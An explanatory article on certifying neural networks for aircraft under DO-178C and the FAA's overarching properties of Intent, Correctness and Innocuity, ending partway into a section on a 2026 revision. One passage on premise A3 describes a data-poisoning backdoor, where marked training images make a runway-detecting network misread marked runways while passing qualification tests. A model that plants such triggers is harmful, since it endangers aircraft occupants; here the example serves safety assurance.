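# Certifying neural networks in avionics through overarching properties

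## How aircraft software is approved and why neural networks do not fit

Avionics are the electronic systems of an aircraft, and a regulator must approve their software before the aircraft can enter service. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. For decades, approval has depended largely on how the developer built the software, including the plans, requirements, reviews and tests. Neural networks are hard to approve this way because their behavior comes from training on data. The overarching properties (Intent, Correctness and Innocuity) are a proposed alternative. They are three claims about the finished product that an applicant would support with a structured argument and evidence, regardless of how the product was developed.

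### From failure conditions to assurance levels

Approval starts with a functional hazard assessment, in which the applicant (the company seeking approval) works out what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped or misbehaved. The assessment produces a list of failure conditions. These are conditions that affect the aircraft, its occupants or other people and result at least partly from one or more failures or errors. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on the system safety rule for transport airplanes, sorts failure conditions into five classes by severity and sets a maximum frequency for each class. Each class also corresponds to a design assurance level (DAL), which determines how rigorous the development must be.

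| Class | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the airplane | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; physical distress, possibly injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
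| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; slightly more work for the crew | On the order of 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required | D |
| No safety effect | At most, inconvenience | No requirement | E |

The one-in-a-billion figure for catastrophic conditions is an average over a whole fleet. Engineers predict how many times the condition will occur in the life of all airplanes of the type, then divide by the hours those airplanes will fly. The rule requires such a condition to be "extremely improbable", so rare that nobody expects it to happen even once in the life of the fleet. The FAA accepts that component failure data are imprecise, and a calculated value up to three times the target can still count as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹.

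The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition dates from the 1960s, when British regulators were preparing to certify Concorde. They estimated that severe accidents occurred about once per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave 10⁻⁷ for all systems together. They then assumed that an airplane had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ for each. The FAA has kept the limit because the safety record of airplanes designed this way has been acceptable.

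Besides meeting the 10⁻⁹ probability limit, applicants must show that no single failure, however unlikely, can lead to a catastrophic condition. They must also address hidden failures that could cause an accident when combined with a second failure. The FAA does not accept a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

These failure-rate calculations are hard to apply to software because it does not wear out at a measurable rate, as a pump does. When software misbehaves, the cause is normally a mistake in its requirements, design or coding that has been present in every copy since the first flight. The FAA calls such a mistake an error and distinguishes it from a failure, although errors may cause failures. Exhaustive tests and direct inspection can find the errors in a simple system. The FAA concedes that exhaustive testing may be impossible for a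 complex or highly integrated system, so it accepts development assurance instead, which is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected the errors. The worse the possible outcome, the more rigorous this work must be, and the DAL indicates the rigor required. Under the conventional approach, a software team working to level A therefore meets the most demanding set of development objectives rather than calculating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ for its code.

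The level depends on what a function does in its particular aircraft, not on the technology behind it. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) assigned level C to a network that finds runways in camera images, in a design where monitors and other navigation sources check its output. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), a study for the FAA by researchers at GE companies, addresses a runway task at level A.

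### What DO-178C requires

Applicants usually get aircraft software approved through DO-178C, a standard that the industry body RTCA published in 2011. The FAA recognizes the standard in its circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). DO-178C sets objectives and describes activities that can satisfy them and the evidence that shows those activities succeeded. An applicant who chooses this route should satisfy every objective that applies at the software's level.

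Much of the standard concerns layers of requirements. In an invented example, the system requirement is that the crew receive a warning when cabin pressure drops too far. A high-level software requirement states what the program must do to meet it, such as setting the warning signal within one second of the pressure reading crossing a threshold. Low-level requirements specify which variable to compare with which constant, how often, and how many low readings in a row should trigger the signal, so that a programmer can then write the code without further guidance.

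Under the traceability rule, as Durand and colleagues describe it, developers must link each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the test cases that check those lines and the test results. Tracing from requirements to code shows that every requirement has been implemented, and tracing back shows that all the code is there for a reason. The second check matters just as much for safety, because a function that nobody asked for will not have been assessed.

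Testers then write their tests from the requirements, including tests with abnormal inputs, and measure how much of the code's structure those tests exercise. The measure is structural coverage, and DO-178C makes it stricter as the level rises:

- Level C requires statement coverage: the tests execute every statement at least once.
- Level B adds decision coverage: every decision in the code comes out both true and false.
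- Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC): the tests show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Suppose the code permits reverse thrust if the aircraft is on the ground and the throttle is at idle. One test with both conditions true executes the statement that permits it. Decision coverage needs a second test in which the decision is false. MC/DC needs three tests: both conditions true, only the first false, and only the second false. A decision with *n* independent conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination would take 2ⁿ. Level D has no structural coverage objective.

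Coverage is a check on the requirements and the tests, and even high coverage does not prove that code is correct. If a line has never run after testers have tried every requirement, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code does something that no requirement called for. This inference works for hand-written code because a programmer wrote each branch to handle a case, and a reviewer can ask what that case was.

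### What a neural network is

A neural network computes outputs from inputs through layers of simple units called neurons. If the input is an image, the first layer receives the brightness of each pixel as a number. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. In many networks that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

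y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

With inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 1, the sum is −1, so ReLU makes the neuron's output 0. If the second weight were −0.5, the sum and the output would both be 0.5. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, and the last layer gives the answer, such as the image coordinates of a runway's corners. Without ReLU, the layers would only multiply and add, and together they would reduce to one linear formula. The bend at zero lets the network represent more complicated relationships.

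Developers use a training program to set a neural network's weights instead of writing them by hand. In supervised training, they collect examples that pair an input xᵢ with the correct answer uᵢ, and the program searches for parameters θ (the weights and biases) that bring the function h_θ as close as possible to the true relationship between inputs and answers. This notation comes from *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021). The program runs a few examples through the network, measures the error with a loss function, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. For their runway detector, Durand and colleagues used 28,442 training images, 5,000 of them synthetic, in batches of four for up to 90,000 rounds. They kept the weights from about round 50,000, where the error on a separate set of images was lowest.

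Early certification efforts concentrate on networks that do not keep learning once they are in an aircraft, which The Air Current calls "frozen" models. A frozen network on suitable hardware gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. Delseny and colleagues describe machine learning as fundamentally stochastic, but chance can enter before a network is frozen, through the sample of data and the starting weights. The case against approving a frozen network under DO-178C therefore does not depend on its output varying between runs on the same input.

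### Where the fit fails

The first difficulty is with requirements. Developers use a neural network when they cannot write down how to do the task. No engineer can specify, pixel by pixel, what makes a patch of gray a runway, for example. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the intended behavior comes implicitly from the training examples. Developers can still write high-level requirements on accuracy or response time, but they lack the low-level requirements from which a programmer would write code.

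Neural networks are also hard to trace to requirements. The program that runs a network is ordinary software, a loop that multiplies, adds and applies ReLU, and a team can develop it under DO-178C. But the same loop could run a runway detector or a speech recognizer. The two differ mostly in their weights, and no single weight can be traced to a requirement. Durand and colleagues contrast this with a Kalman filter, a conventional method of estimating position from noisy sensors, whose parameters engineers derive from physics or requirements. A network may have millions of parameters, and nobody can isolate what one of them contributes to the output.

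An applicant could correctly trace the requirement "detect the runway" to the network as a whole, but every weight would then have the same justification, so the trace would not help anyone find behavior that no requirement called for. Tracing requirements to the training data is more informative, and Durand and colleagues see certification moving in that direction. This is still not enough because, as they also note, developers could produce many different models from the same data.

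Structural coverage means almost nothing for a neural network. One image sends execution through the entire loop. A typical image leaves some sums positive and others negative, so it takes the ReLU decision both ways, and because that decision contains only one condition, MC/DC adds nothing. Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that a single test case can reach 100% coverage. Every neuron computes its sum on every input, but the network's behavior depends on which results ReLU then sets to zero, since each pattern of zero and nonzero neurons amounts to a different linear formula. A network with only 100 ReLU neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable patterns, about 10³⁰. Many of them may never occur, but each test exercises only one. Collins Aerospace, a maker of avionics, concluded in a presentation (2023) that full coverage of a network does not reveal unintended behavior, missing requirements or insufficient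 data.

Testing every input is impossible in practice, even for a tiny image. In a 128-pixel image with 8 bits of brightness per pixel, each pixel can take 2⁸ = 256 values, so the number of possible images is 256¹²⁸ = 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸. A computer that tested a billion images per second would need more than 10²⁹¹ years to test them all, and a real camera frame has thousands of times as many pixels.

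A conventional function with sixteen 64-bit inputs has exactly as many possible inputs, and regulators approve such functions. But a tester can infer more from a sample of those inputs than from a sample of a network's. In hand-written code, the branches divide the inputs into cases, and an engineer who reads the code can argue that one test from the middle of a case and a few from its edges represent the rest of that case. An engineer cannot find such cases by reading a network's weights. A small change in the input can also produce a large change in the output, which Durand and colleagues list as a major failure mode of learned models, so a passed test is weak evidence even about the images most like the one tested. Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues, in *Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, cite earlier work which concluded that, for complex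 networks, testing alone cannot in practice give as much confidence as the DO-178C objectives do.

The mismatch matters more at stricter software levels. It is comparatively mild at level D, which has no coverage objective. At level A, where an undetected error has the worst consequences, an applicant would get the least evidence for the effort. Several groups are developing additional objectives for data and training to repair the process.

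The regulations allow other approaches. The FAA describes DO-178C as an acceptable means of compliance, or a way to show that a product meets the regulations, and says that it is not the only one. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) also permits alternatives if they ensure an equivalent level of software safety. Tracing and coverage are ways of gaining confidence that the software does what people need and nothing harmful. This raises the question of whether an applicant could argue for those conclusions directly, and whether a regulator could approve a network based on evidence about the product rather than a prescribed series of development steps.

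## The three overarching properties

In December 2015, the FAA invited specialists from industry and government in several countries to a workshop on generalizing the existing assurance objectives for software, hardware and complete systems into a small set. By the fall of 2016, they had reduced the objectives to three statements about a finished product. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) gives the settled text and explains it. C. Michael Holloway, a NASA researcher, helped write the properties, but his explanation is not official guidance.

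### How the group settled the text

The group first called its statements "meta-objectives", but changed the name to discourage comparisons with the objectives in DO-178C. Most of those objectives concern a step in development, whereas a property concerns the finished product.

The FAA presented the three properties to the public at a workshop in Texas in September 2016. Attendees received them on a handout with no written explanation, and Holloway reports that their opinions ranged from "madder than a wet hen" to "ready and rarin' to go". Tammy Reeve of the consultancy Patmos Engineering belonged to the group, and according to the company's page *Overarching Properties*, people worried mostly about training, consistency, oversight, acceptance by other countries' authorities, and whether the approach would save money. Enough of the reaction was positive for the work to continue.

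The group spent most of 2017 and 2018 trying to write criteria for deciding whether a product possesses the properties. It tried direct criteria, which an evaluator would apply to the product, and indirect criteria, which an evaluator would apply to the applicant's proposed process. Meanwhile, a European research project called RESSAC (Re-Engineering and Streamlining the Standards for Avionics Certification) tried out the properties in case studies. According to IRT St Exupery's *RESSAC_Use_Case*, the project's public repository, RESSAC came from the same FAA initiative and was hosted at the institute in Toulouse. The case studies ended in the summer of 2018 and exposed deficiencies in both kinds of criteria, but Holloway does not describe those deficiencies further.

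The group then changed its approach to evaluation from fixed criteria to explicit arguments. An applicant would write an argument that the product has the properties, and the authority would judge it. The group settled the text of the properties in April 2019, with mostly editorial changes from the 2016 version. Daw and Holloway recount in *From Skepticism to Understanding* that a separate introduction to writing and assessing the arguments followed in January 2022.

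### What each property means

The three statements are short, and nearly every phrase in them has its own definition. Lightly reworded, they are:

- **Intent:** the defined intended behavior captures the desired behavior correctly and completely.
- **Correctness:** under foreseeable operating conditions, the implementation correctly carries out its defined intended behavior.
- **Innocuity:** parts of the implementation that the defined intended behavior does not call for have no unacceptable impact.

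The desired behavior consists of the needs and constraints that the stakeholders express. Stakeholders are people with an interest in what the product is designed to do and the authority to influence it. Their needs always include those from the safety assessment and the regulations. The defined intended behavior is the record of these needs and constraints, usually a set of requirements. The implementation is the hardware or software for which the applicant seeks approval.

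The group deliberately coined these phrases and avoided "requirements", "validation" and "verification" in the statements, because people tend to ignore a word's definition when they already have a meaning in mind. The labels have no meaning of their own, and Holloway remarks that Angie, Deanna and Trish would work equally well.

Suppose a company wants approval for the unit that reads the pressure sensor and sets the cabin-pressure warning signal from the previous section. The crew need the warning early enough to put on their oxygen masks. The safety assessment also requires the unit to report a dead sensor instead of staying silent. Pilots need the unit not to raise a false alarm when they land at a very high airport, where low cabin pressure is normal. The unit has Intent if its written requirements capture all of these needs accurately. If the requirements leave out high airports, the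 unit lacks Intent, even if every written requirement is correct.

The unit has Correctness if it meets its requirements under foreseeable operating conditions. One requirement, for example, is to set the signal within one second of the pressure crossing the threshold. Foreseeable operating conditions are all known normal and abnormal conditions inside and outside the unit, including routine flight, a noisy sensor and a brief loss of power.

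Holloway warns against two extremes in drawing up these conditions: dismissing a conceivable condition because it seems extremely improbable, and demanding that applicants consider everything anyone can imagine. Regulators already have to balance the two, and the properties would not change how they do it. Holloway thinks history shows that underestimation is the greater danger, so the group did not soften "all known" with a phrase such as "reasonably expected to occur".

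Innocuity concerns any part of the unit that the requirements do not call for. Suppose the manufacturer adapted the unit from an older model with a maintenance mode that sends test messages over the aircraft's data network, and no requirement for the new aircraft calls for this mode. The manufacturer would have to show that the mode has no unacceptable impact, meaning one that compromises the safety assessment. For example, it would have to show that the mode cannot start in flight and crowd out messages that other systems depend on.

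The group allowed surplus parts partly so that manufacturers could reuse existing items. Innocuity also gives extra protection against badly handled derived requirements, which arise from design decisions and do not trace directly to a higher-level requirement. For instance, an engineer might average five sensor readings to suppress noise, which would delay the warning. Derived requirements should be recorded, and safety specialists should analyze them.

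A product can have some of the properties without the others. Holloway describes one that has Intent and Innocuity but lacks Correctness. Its record is right and it does nothing harmful, but the implementation is wrong in some way. An example would be a pressure unit that gives every warning properly but logs the wrong time for it. Holloway also cites the conventional wisdom that many errors, perhaps most, are errors in the requirements. A product with such an error lacks Intent but may have Correctness, because it does exactly what the faulty requirements call for. It may or may not have Innocuity. The pressure unit with the old maintenance mode could have Intent and Correctness but lack Innocuity, if its requirements are complete and its warning always works but the leftover function disturbs other equipment.

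Approval requires all three properties. Holloway considers a possible exception for products that cannot affect safety at all, which arguably don't need Innocuity, but replies that they possess it trivially, so requiring it does no harm.

Applicants may address the properties in any order, and the product has to possess them only when the authority considers it for approval. In theory, an applicant could therefore leave all the evidence until the end. Holloway expects that an applicant who did this would finish much later than planned and at a much higher cost.

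### Requisites, assumptions and constraints

The statements and definitions fully define the properties. The rest of the text governs when and how an applicant can show that a product possesses them.

Six requisites must exist before the applicant can show anything: the defined intended behavior, a definition of the failure conditions, a record of the safety assessment, a record of the foreseeable operating conditions, the DAL assignments and the implementation. The first is the most important because all three properties depend on it. The developer of a neural network must also record the intended behavior, even though much of it comes from training examples. Requiring the implementation prevents an applicant from relying on a design or a prototype without using the actual product in the demonstration.

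The applicant must state two assumptions but need not justify them. The first is that the stakeholders know enough to express what they need. Aviation authorities have long inferred competence from a company's success in following the guidelines and regulations, and the group expected this to keep working. If it does not, Holloway suggests turning the assumption into a constraint. The second assumption is that the properties do not cover the performance of the safety assessment. The assessment supplies needs for Intent and determines which impacts are unacceptable for Innocuity, so a hazard that the assessors overlook could weaken both.

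Eight constraints limit what counts as a legitimate demonstration. Applicants must define and follow a process for ensuring that the product has the properties. They must show that the record is correct and complete by means that suit the DAL, so a level A product needs a stronger demonstration than a level D product. The implementation must be correct when it operates in the integrated system or in a representative environment. The safety assessment must address the whole implementation, because examining only the surplus parts could miss how they interact with the required ones. Other constraints concern the criteria for judging evidence, control over changes, and data for manufacturing identical copies.

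The constraint most relevant to neural networks concerns tiers, the intermediate layers between the record and the product. The Correctness statement requires only that the implementation match the record, but Holloway says that nobody has a trustworthy way to show this directly except in unrealistically simple cases. Developers who work through tiers must therefore define a way to show that the tiers are correct with respect to one another and to the record.

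Holloway illustrates this with five tiers, numbered from 0 (the record) to 4 (the implementation). In conventional software, tiers 1 to 3 could be the high-level requirements, the low-level requirements and the source code. The applicant could show that each tier from 1 to 4 is correct with respect to the tier before it, and then explain why this chain makes tier 4 correct with respect to tier 0.

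The constraint applies only when developers use tiers, so a neural network developer does not have to invent low-level requirements. Without them, however, the developer has to justify a much longer step from the requirements to the trained network. That step is close to the direct comparison for which Holloway sees no trustworthy method.

### Whether the properties are sufficient

Holloway distinguishes whether the three properties are sufficient for approval from whether a given product possesses them. The properties are sufficient if no product could possess all of them and still have a deficiency that should prevent its approval. Testing a product more thoroughly can help determine whether it possesses the properties, but cannot settle whether they are sufficient.

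He introduces the distinction with a thought experiment about a world with an oracle named Quinn, who is always right. If Quinn says that the software for an automated landing system is suitable for an aircraft, a regulator can approve it without knowing how anyone built it or even which regulations apply.

Quinn then playfully refuses to answer questions about suitability. He will say only whether a product has Intent, Correctness and Innocuity, and he tells the regulator to be confident in approving it only if he answers yes to all three. The regulator still does not need to know anything about the development process, or even what the three words mean. A "no" would not prove the product unsuitable, but the regulator should not approve it without more information.

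The real world has no oracle, but Holloway argues that an authority can still confidently approve a product if it has every property in a sufficient set.

Holloway counts this informal argument as suggestive evidence that the properties are sufficient. It is weak evidence because sufficiency is a premise of the story, in which Quinn tells the regulator that three yeses are enough. The story does explain why approval could rest on the product alone if both answers were known. Holloway says that sufficiency is an assumption nobody has conclusively demonstrated.

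Holloway's better evidence is a challenge from the 2016 workshop, where supporters of the properties asked doubters to conceive of a product that has all three but also has flaws that should keep it off an aircraft. Nobody had done so by July 2019. Holloway accepts that this is not proof but considers it suggestive, just as a scientific hypothesis gains support when attempts to refute it fail. He also calls attempts to formalize an argument for sufficiency promising but incomplete.

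The breadth of the definitions partly explains why the challenge is hard to meet. Suppose a critic proposes a pressure unit that gives perfect warnings but overheats and starts a fire. A defender can reply that the safety assessment should have identified the fire hazard, which would make a temperature limit one of the stakeholders' needs. If the requirements omit the limit, the unit lacks Intent. If they include it and the unit exceeds it, the unit lacks Correctness. The same reply works against most flaws a critic can describe in advance.

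But this defense relies on the stakeholders' knowledge and on the safety assessment, which the text assumes or leaves outside the properties. It also works less well against surprises, because foreseeable operating conditions include only known conditions. A product could possess all three properties and still fail in circumstances that nobody had thought of. That failure would be a counterexample only if a regulator should have refused approval because of a flaw that nobody could have known about.

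Holloway also points out that nobody has shown in the abstract that the current approaches are sufficient. Regulators trust them because of their long and impressive record in practice, and he suggests that practical sufficiency may be enough for the properties too. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands a proof, but it does not give the properties a record of their own, and DO-178C earned most of its record on conventional products.

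Later criticism has also concerned how people would use the properties. In 2025, Daw and Holloway set out to correct five misconceptions, including the beliefs that the properties are too abstract to be practical and that they apply only to aviation. None of the five concerns whether the properties are sufficient. Daw and Holloway cite nobody who holds these beliefs, to avoid embarrassing them, so readers cannot compare the replies with the original criticisms.

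### How an applicant shows possession

Holloway says that the second question, whether a product possesses the properties, also has no certain answer in current practice, except perhaps in impractically simple cases. Authorities will therefore still need insight into how the developer built the product, though perhaps of a different kind. An applicant could even propose DO-178C as the process for ensuring that the product possesses the properties, and Holloway recommends this as an easy way to try them for the first time. He insists that the properties would supplement the existing route and that nobody who prefers DO-178C would have to give it up.

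The overarching properties differ from an established standard mainly in what the applicant has to justify. Under an established standard, as Daw and Holloway explain, experts have already agreed on the objectives, and the applicant negotiates with the authority over how to meet them. Under the overarching properties, the applicant must also propose the objectives and argue that meeting them is enough. This requires a property argument, a structured argument that the product has one of the three properties. It consists of premises, each of which needs its own evidence, and the reasoning that connects them to the conclusion.

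Daw and Holloway also warn against treating the properties as synonyms for technical qualities such as robustness. If a product needs to tolerate disturbed inputs, the applicant should record the required tolerance as part of Intent. Tests or analyses of that tolerance are evidence for Correctness, and the applicant still has to argue that the chosen methods are sufficient. For similar reasons, they object to early attempts to define the properties mathematically and automate the arguments. They want people to work out by hand what counts as sufficient reasoning for a new technology before they automate it.

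Daw, Beecher and colleagues (2021) report in *Overarching Properties as means of compliance* that regulators worried this freedom would lead every applicant to submit a different argument in a different format, making applications slow and difficult to evaluate. The paper suggests a common notation, a library of approved argument patterns, and limits on which parts of a system applicants may argue for in this way. Holloway wrote in 2019 that it was too soon to know whether evaluating arguments would work in practice.

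### Trials on conventional products

Several teams have tried the properties on products without machine learning. *Leveling Arguments: Easier Said Than Done* compared the arguments needed at levels A and D for the control system of an auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies an aircraft with power separately from its main engines. Daw and Holloway cite the study as evidence that the approach scales with criticality, although its title suggests that this is difficult. Another team wrote an argument for QGen, a program that generates code from engineers' graphical models, in a project that Daw and colleagues say the FAA oversaw. A NASA researcher applied the properties to SAFEGUARD, a geofencing system that keeps drones within permitted areas, after its developers had built it.

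The most detailed of these accounts is a 2021 study by Daw and colleagues of a drone that avoids collisions by predicting its own motion. Their argument covers only the on-board model that makes the predictions, and they propose existing standards for the rest of the system. They chose the model because DO-178C fits it badly. The model performs long physics calculations, and low-level requirements for the intermediate values would not meaningfully capture what it must do. They see a similarity to machine learning, where people also care about whether the output stays within safe bounds, not about each internal step.

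For Intent, the team used a second model as the reference. This off-board model is highly accurate, and engineers calibrate it with test data from the real drone, but it needs too much memory and its response time is unpredictable. The on-board model sacrifices some accuracy to produce its output on schedule. Its requirements specify how closely it must match the reference, how it must handle abnormal inputs, and how much time and memory it may use.

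The plan for Correctness is to test the on-board model across the drone's whole flight envelope, the range of speeds and loads in which it can fly safely. Engineers compare the model's outputs with the reference, identify any errors larger than a conservative margin, and show that these errors do not make the drone's control system unsafe.

For Innocuity, the team worked in the opposite direction, starting from the assumption that the model had no behavior beyond its requirements. They then looked for defeaters (reasons to doubt this claim) and turned them into premises that needed support. The premises cover unresolved known problems, numerical instability, and unexpected behavior that robustness tests might reveal.

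These trials show that engineers can write detailed arguments about realistic products. They are weaker evidence that independent applicants could do so, or that regulators would accept the results, because members of the group that developed the properties helped write all four studies. One Innocuity premise in the drone argument is that the model uses none of several technologies, including machine learning, that commonly cause unintended behavior. An applicant with a neural network could not include this premise, although Daw and colleagues say the argument would still be valid without it.

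## The argument for a neural-network component

One premise of the drone argument was that the model used no machine learning. An applicant with a neural network needs to replace that premise with others about data, training and the ways a network can go wrong. Delseny and colleagues observed in 2021 that the three properties are too abstract to serve as a complete means of compliance without refinement, and they thought a version specific to machine learning could be developed.

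Researchers at GE have since attempted this for the FAA. Paul, Prince and colleagues set out a generic argument for neural networks, the first to their knowledge, in *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (2023). Largely the same team revised it in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, published in July 2026. Neither report is FAA policy.

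Paul and colleagues wanted to state exactly which conditions would justify each claim, however hard those conditions might be to meet, and to make the argument reusable for other networks. The first aim led to some very demanding premises, and the team concedes that one of them may be impossible to guarantee.

### The assumed architecture

The argument assumes a chain of four parts. In the 2026 example, a system uses camera images to keep an airplane on the runway centerline after touchdown:

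1. The **upstream component** prepares the sensor data. In the example, it crops each image and shrinks it to a small grid of gray values.
2. The **input filter** blocks inputs unlike those in the network's training data.
3. The **trained network** computes the output, which is the airplane's distance from the centerline and its angle to it.
4. The **downstream component** uses the output. In the example, this is the flight management system, which decides how to correct the steering.

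The input filter and the trained network form the network component, the software unit that the applicant wants approved. The argument applies to networks trained on labeled examples before deployment, although the team thinks engineers could adapt it to other techniques.

Pre-processing lies outside the network component, so the applicant verifies it separately. But the argument in the 2026 report depends on the assumption that pre-processing treats data exactly the same way during development, qualification and flight. If the aircraft's software shrank images slightly differently from the developers' software, the network would receive a kind of input that nobody had tested, and the qualification results might no longer hold.

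The team separates development, which includes training and the developers' own tests, from qualification, which verifies the finished component for certification. The two activities use logically independent data sets so that neither can bias the other.

### The notation and the rule about evidence

The team wrote one property argument for each property in the Friendly Argument Notation, which Holloway published in 2020. An argument in this notation is structured text with three blocks, which begin with the phrases "Believing", "Is justified by applying" and "To these premises". They contain the claim, the reasoning and the premises. Lightly reworded, the 2023 argument for Innocuity is:

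- **Believing** that the network component possesses Innocuity
- **is justified by applying** the reasoning that no part of the component outside its requirements has an unacceptable impact
- **to these premises:** (C1) the component's safety assessment identifies every failure mode that can lead to an unacceptable impact, and (C2) the component's requirements mitigate the effects of every failure mode identified.

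A glossary defines each technical term, so that "failure mode" or "unacceptable impact" means the same thing throughout. Engineers can also redraw the text as a diagram in the Goal Structuring Notation, which industry already accepts. The claim becomes the top goal and the premises become the goals below it. Paul and colleagues drew such diagrams, marking in red the goals for which they had not yet produced evidence.

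Every premise needs its own evidence. The three arguments of 2023 have eleven premises in total, and approval requires all three properties, so one unsupported premise leaves the case incomplete. Paul and colleagues call an argument valid when evidence has shown all its premises to be true. Logicians would call such an argument sound, because they use "valid" for any argument whose conclusion follows from its premises, even if the premises are false. An argument can therefore be valid in the logicians' sense without establishing anything about a particular network.

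Holloway describes an argument as an attempt to convince others of a claim through reasoning. A tool may prove a mathematical statement about a network, and an applicant may offer that proof as evidence for a premise. People still have to judge whether the evidence is good enough and whether the premises together show that the property holds.

### Intent

Paul and colleagues support the claim of Intent with four premises.

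Premise A1 is that the requirements correctly address all the stakeholders' constraints on the component. This is nearly the definition of Intent, and it would appear in an argument about any software. Premise A2 is that there is a way to verify that the component meets the requirements. A requirement to "recognize the runway reliably" would fail this premise unless it specified how often, how accurately and in what conditions the component must do so.

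Premise A3, which is specific to machine learning, states that the development data contain no malicious inputs. Suppose an attacker adds images with a small painted mark to the training data, labeled so that the network learns to misread any runway with that mark. If no qualification image shows the mark, the network could pass every qualification test. The premise concerns the data themselves because testing the finished component cannot be relied on to reveal such an attack.

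Premise A4 is that the design deals correctly with off-nominal inputs, those outside the range the developers trained the network for. Development data are always sparse somewhere, and a network is prone to error where it was trained on few or no examples. The input filter exists mainly to satisfy this premise.

The team places premises about data under Intent, which concerns the record of what people want, because the development data play roughly the role that low-level requirements play in conventional software. They determine in detail what the program will do. The analogy is loose, because the same data can produce many different networks. Clean and relevant data are therefore necessary for Intent but give little information about which of those networks the developers ended up with.

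### Correctness

The conclusion of the Correctness argument is that the component meets its requirements. The property requires this "under foreseeable operating conditions", but the team argues for it "under the qualification data", which stand in for those conditions. Five premises support the conclusion.

Premise B1 is that the developers trained the network on the intended development data. Without this premise, the data checked under Intent might not be the data used to train the network.

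Premise B2 states that the qualification data adequately represent the foreseeable operating conditions. It justifies the substitution in the claim, and everything testers learn from the data depends on it. Paul and colleagues say this premise may be impossible to guarantee. An operating condition that varies continuously, such as the angle of the sun, has infinitely many values, but any data set contains only finitely many.

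Premises B3 and B4 together state that the component satisfies all its requirements. Technical qualities such as accuracy and stability become relevant to these premises when engineers write them into requirements, with tolerances from the safety assessment. Without a stability requirement, a proof that the network is stable would not support the argument.

The last premise is that the finished implementation handles off-nominal inputs correctly. Paul and colleagues call it B4 in their general description and B5 in their worked example, which has five Correctness premises. Under A4, the design must provide for such inputs, and under B5, the implementation must then do what the design says. B5 concerns the robustness of the component, meaning that it responds properly to abnormal inputs. Paul and colleagues distinguish this from the robustness of a network, which means that tiny changes to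 an input do not disrupt its output.

### Innocuity

Nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements, so an applicant cannot pick out its surplus parts and show that each is harmless. Paul and colleagues therefore argue for Innocuity by considering what harm the component as a whole could contribute to. Under C1 the safety assessment finds every dangerous failure mode, and under C2 the requirements mitigate them all. If the component also meets its requirements, which is the conclusion of the Correctness argument, then no unacceptable impact can occur, so no part of the component can cause one.

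The team therefore cannot show Innocuity without first showing Correctness. Paul and colleagues see no problem with that, since approval requires all three properties anyway, but they call the approach an "ad-hoc solution" for use until somebody finds a principled way to identify the parts of a network.

### Evidence at the lowest safety-relevant level

The 2023 example was a level D network that estimates the charge of a flight recorder's backup battery. Paul and colleagues proposed evidence for each premise, modeled on what DO-178C and ARP4754A, the industry's guidelines for developing aircraft systems, already specify for that level.

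| Premise | Subject | Evidence proposed at level D |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Requirements cover stakeholders' constraints | Review of the requirements |
| A2 | Requirements can be verified | Review of the qualification plan |
| A3 | No malicious development data | Premise omitted |
| A4 | Design provides for off-nominal inputs | Review of requirements and design documents |
| B1 | Training used the intended data | Premise omitted |
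| B2 | Qualification data represent operating conditions | Review of the data |
| B3, B4 | Component meets its requirements | Verification results, using the qualification data where a requirement depends on data |
| B5 | Implementation handles off-nominal inputs | Results of robustness tests |
| C1 | All failure modes identified | Review of the component's safety assessment |
| C2 | Identified failure modes mitigated | Review of the requirements against the failure modes |

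They omitted A3 and B1 because developers of level D software do not normally have to review low-level requirements or check the code against them, and the development data are the nearest equivalent to those requirements. Of the nine remaining premises, six rest on a reviewer's judgment and three on test results. This may be proportionate when the worst outcome is a minor failure, but it would be weak support at level A, particularly for B2 and C1, which are claims about everything that could happen.

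The standard for sufficient level D evidence also comes from the documents that the properties are meant to offer an alternative to. Paul and colleagues acknowledge this and list the reliance on DO-178C as something to improve. The 2026 report contains no equivalent list for level A. It leaves the choice of methods to the applicant, who must write a plan as detailed as one for DO-178C and suited to the assurance level. The applicant must also restate each premise for the particular product and often split it into smaller premises that specific evidence can support.

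*Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* (Späth, Varchev and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence of how much of this work an applicant could reuse. It presents arguments for three machine-learning systems with different applications, training processes and data sets. The arguments shared some features, but the strategies for demonstrating assurance differed with the technology and its use. An applicant can probably start from a generic set of premises, but most of the effort is likely to go into the material supporting them, which has to be new each time.

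### What changed by 2026

For the 2026 revision, the team chose a harder example and assumed that the runway system was a level A application. Working through its risks exposed several gaps in the earlier argument.

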